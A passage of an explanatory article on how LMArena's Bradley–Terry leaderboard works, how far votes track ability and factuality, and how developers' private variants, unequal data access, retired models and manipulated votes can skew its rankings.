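| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1288 | 238 | 80% |

The last row is evidence of progress. After the adjustment for style, voters who don't know which model is which should prefer the 2026 leader to the original GPT-4 about four times in five. The two need not have met in many battles, because Arena can compare them through chains of shared opponents. The figure therefore relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply along those chains.

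All the scores in the table come from one fit, so they can be compared, but subtracting scores from different dates is riskier. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a score as a result against the other models in the pool, and both the pool and the method keep changing. Arena has altered its filters, weights and regression terms, and applied some of those changes to old votes as well as new ones. The zero point is also arbitrary. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that calculates the leaderboards, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124 in an example with data released in July 2025, against 1445 in the mid-November list. The model did not change between the two, so the 321-point difference is not a measure of improvement. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards. Anyone using it to measure progress would do better to compare models within a list before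 comparing one list with another.

### Preference and ability

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in that July 2025 example. If it represents the best models of mid-2025, about sixteen months of progress produced an expected score of 61% against the old leader. Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, rose sharply over much the same period. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest tier, was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

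The two results are compatible because they measure different things. FrontierMath measures the share of fixed problems that a model solves, while Arena measures how often voters prefer a model's answers to whatever they happened to ask. On many everyday prompts, a stronger model can do little better than a weaker one. Suppose voters split evenly between two models on 90% of prompts, and the stronger model wins 90% of battles on the remaining 10%, which are harder. Its overall expected score is 54%, equivalent to a lead of 28 points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be 382 points.

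Arena and other tests can differ in the order they rank models, as well as in the size of the gaps between them. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of Tier 4, the strongest known result on one of the hardest mathematics tests. Yet two months after Astra joined Arena's text leaderboard, no OpenAI model ranked above 23rd there. A reader who took the leaderboard as a general ranking of ability would have missed Astra's strength in mathematics.

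In July 2026, Arena examined whether votes track correctness. It took about 130,000 battles from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard, extracted more than two million factual claims from the answers, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. About 87% of the claims in the text battles were true. Across models, preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". When factuality counted for more, OpenAI's models tended to rise in the ranking, while many of the top models by votes fell.

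This is good evidence that a high Arena score doesn't imply accuracy, but the audit covers only claims that can be checked on the web, and AI systems did the checking. It also doesn't penalize a model for making no claims, so a model that declined every question would do well on factuality and badly with voters. Such cases weaken the correlation even though no voter is fooled. Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines votes and factuality in one Bradley–Terry fit, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. When both answers in a battle contain checkable claims, the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins on factuality, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win.

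AI judges disagree with Arena's voters too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 compare answers from 22 models to 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent for the rest. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall's tau correlation of 0.48 with Arena's, which means they put a random pair of models in the same order as Arena about 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their correlation with the ranking the same judge produced when it compared every pair was much higher, at 0.90, so using a fixed opponent explains little of the disagreement with Arena. It is harder to tell whether the judge or the voters ranked the models better, because the prompts were deliberately difficult, unlike Arena's usual mix, and AI judges have biases of their own. In a summary of its research, Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often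 than humans prefer those answers.

### Why votes are still useful

Arena's main advantage over a fixed test is its supply of new questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so a developer can't raise a score by training on a leaked answer key. Because Arena needs no answer key, it can also compare answers to requests with no single correct response, such as a letter to a landlord or advice on a lesson plan. Its scores also have no maximum. A benchmark can barely rank the best models once they all score 97%, but voters can still choose between two excellent answers. Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That is close to the truth for a company choosing a chatbot for the public, but the argument is weaker where users can't see the errors, as with a legal citation or a drug dose.

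Arena has tried to address the problem of easy prompts by sorting them. Its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity, and Arena reports that these separate models more sharply. An earlier category for hard prompts included about a third of all prompts. Eight further leaderboards cover occupations such as law, medicine and software. The Expert label applies only to the prompts. Voters may ask a specialist's question without being able to judge the answer, so the ranking does not measure expert opinion.

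Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on multi-step tasks and draws on users' behavior during the work, including whether they download the files a model produced, express disapproval or ask it to try again. These signals can reveal a failure that a quick vote would miss, but someone has to define each one. Arena's measure of steerability, or how well a model responds to correction, at first counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit and one that made many had more chances to pass. Arena changed the definition in September 2026 to reward getting things right the first time. Two weeks later it revised a similar measure of how models handle command-line errors, and many models changed rank.

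## Selective testing, unequal data and manipulated votes on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, and the larger one, Maverick, soon took second place on Arena, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports. The version in second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned to suit human preferences. Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public, and it ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that many score gaps on the leaderboard were small.

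Arena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 battle results and promised to update its policy. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by attributing the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison also reproduces.

Soon afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's rules favored a few large developers. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and most of the others worked at universities. The paper discloses this and explains that the study grew out of Cohere's own submissions. In late 2024 the company's researchers noticed that their model appeared in fewer battles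 than proprietary ones. When they asked Arena's organizers why, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the paper's main claims.

### Private variants

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that its developer tests on Arena under an alias. The developer sees how each variant scores and can release only the best one. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic labs. They attributed another 16 to Meta on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. Some attributions may be wrong, and Meta's count was probably higher than usual because it was preparing Llama 4 during this period.

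The paper calls this an "unstated policy" that benefited selected providers. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy LMSYS (2024) published that month has a section on unreleased models. But LMArena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear on this. LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. At least some of those nine were variants Cohere had submitted for the study.

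### What a developer gains by picking the best variant

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will overstate the model's strength. When opponents are evenly matched, the standard error of a score based on n votes is approximately

standard error = (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n = 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's score is about 6.3 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 13 points too high. That is half the gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard of November 22, 2026.

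The two sides nearly agree on the gain from testing identical variants. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 18 for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain, and an exact calculation gives about 14. LMArena is also right that this error shrinks as new votes arrive. If the winning variant collected another 9,000 votes after release, its score would be only about 3 points too high.

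Larger gains require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. The same arithmetic, applied to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, separates real differences from luck:

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | Real part | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain grows but the part due to luck shrinks. New votes will not remove the rest of the gain, because voters do prefer the chosen variant.

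Singh and colleagues also simulated this case, but the second version of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These results are incompatible because more variants can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation. The higher figure appears to be left over from an earlier version, which LMArena had criticized for using an arbitrary spread of scores. The 50-point figure also depends on an assumed spread, since it implies that the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the sampling error from 3,000 votes.

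The paper includes some evidence from Arena itself. Cohere submitted two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with confidence intervals extending about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is well within sampling error. The trial therefore shows no fault in Arena's scoring, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit.

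Two different variants of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. Their confidence intervals extended 25 to 29 points from the first score and 18 to 23 from the second. For two equally good variants chosen in advance, chance would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. That makes a real difference likely, but one pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

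The remaining disagreement is whether a real gain of this kind is a problem. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This defense is reasonable if the aim is to find the model that Arena's voters like most, but weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability. A developer can improve its position by choosing the variant that best suits the voters, and developers who test only one version can't do this. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows how a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one when its developer chooses among variants.

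### Who receives the data

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data. When a developer runs its own model for Arena, it receives every prompt that users send to that model. A developer whose model is hosted by another company can request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the paper's number, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models, and the paper counts open-weight models separately. The two groups together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

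The paper also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On the busiest days in its sample, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the Allen Institute for AI's models never exceeded about 3%. These daily rates come from small samples. OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 battles on February 28, 2025, just after GPT-4.5 Preview came out, when a new model most needed votes. LMArena explained that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, but the developers of those models still received more data.

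To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
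|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. LMArena objected that an AI judge had chosen the winners, with no human votes. "The Leaderboard Illusion" notes that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the effect of a particular kind of training.

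Training on conversations could make a model more helpful without adding to the knowledge that a multiple-choice test measures, so the flat MMLU score does not prove that the model learned only to do well on Arena. The experiment does show that Arena data can help a model with Arena-like prompts, at least when an AI judge rates the answers. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena's limit on common prompts reduces the effect of such repeats on the scores.

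### Models that leave the pool

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing users 205 of 243 models, without announcing it. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones.

Retiring a model can distort a ranking if users' requests change afterward. In the authors' simulation, four models competed in 1,000 battles, mostly on one type of task, and then 1,000 more, mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. If D left halfway through, its record came mainly from the first task, which it was bad at. The fit then ranked A and D lower, and B and C higher, than when all four models stayed.

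The simulation used extreme differences between tasks and only four models, so it can't show how large the error is on Arena. But the mechanism applies to Arena, because Bradley–Terry assumes fixed strengths and Arena's mix of prompts has changed. English fell from more than 80% of prompts in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025. Arena's later reweighting corrects for pairings that occur too often or too rarely, but it can't show how a retired model would have handled prompts it never received.

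### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and they adopt one of the five in full:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants permanently | Not adopted: Arena shares the results privately, and developers can withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers can test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
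| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: the policy sets no quotas |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted: public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena changed its rules on selection during 2026. In April, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The current version omits the example, but it is unclear whether Arena has stopped the practice.

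Since September 18, 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. Arena originally planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but has no public vote threshold. The tag deals well with the sampling error in a winning variant's score, but it does not show how many variants the developer tried or reduce any real advantage gained by choosing the one voters liked most.

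Other rules address the Llama 4 problem more directly. Developers who want a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers "to help them improve their models", so those who test more receive more data.

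### Added votes, prompts and entrants

Developers gained all of these advantages while following Arena's rules. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how deliberate manipulation could affect the ranking. They added up to 10,000 votes or prompts, or up to 10 copies of an existing model, to a public dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, without interfering with the live site.

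Dishonest votes lifted a model by up to 20 places, and some of those votes were in battles where it did not appear. Honest votes on carefully chosen prompts lifted one by up to 15. For example, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added battles in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Adding copies of other models also produced gains of up to 15 places. Combining extra entrants with chosen prompts moved one model up 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than 10 places. The models that moved most easily tended to have scores just below those of a cluster of others.

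These methods work because a model's rank depends on which other models are in the pool. Fleisig and colleagues compare this with the Borda count, in which voters rank all the candidates and a candidate earns a point each time a voter places a rival below it. Suppose A and B are the only candidates and three of five voters prefer B, so B wins. Then C enters, and the first three voters rank the candidates B, A, C, while the other two rank them A, C, B. A earns 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and B earns 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6, so A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

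A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order when every pair meets equally often, because it then ranks models by total wins. If the results followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, adding C would not change the order of A and B. In this example they don't, because B beats A even though A always beats C and B beats C only 60% of the time. Real leaderboards contain milder versions of this inconsistency. Even without any manipulation, including or excluding one family of models in the Arena data moved some others by as many as four places.

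Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, which makes adding many weak models less useful. With this change, the largest gain from added entrants fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8. They suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally to counter chosen prompts. To counter dishonest votes, they suggest verifying voters, looking for people whose votes consistently help one model, and stopping users from skipping many battles without voting. Arena already filters out anomalous voters, but the study did not test how many of its own added votes such a filter would catch.

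Having more votes also gives a leaderboard some protection. In the dataset, moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, or 2% of the total, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The same share of the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 would be about 180,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, some of which have about as many votes as the dataset, are easier to manipulate.

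Far fewer votes can change the order of nearly tied models. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. In an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, reversing three votes or deleting five changed which model came first. They chose these votes with complete knowledge of the data, whereas random changes had almost no effect on the overall ranking. Making two models change places with no overlap between their confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average.

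Rankings based on sports results rather than human votes can also be this sensitive. In a FiveThirtyEight dataset of professional basketball results, reversing 15 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top-ranked team.
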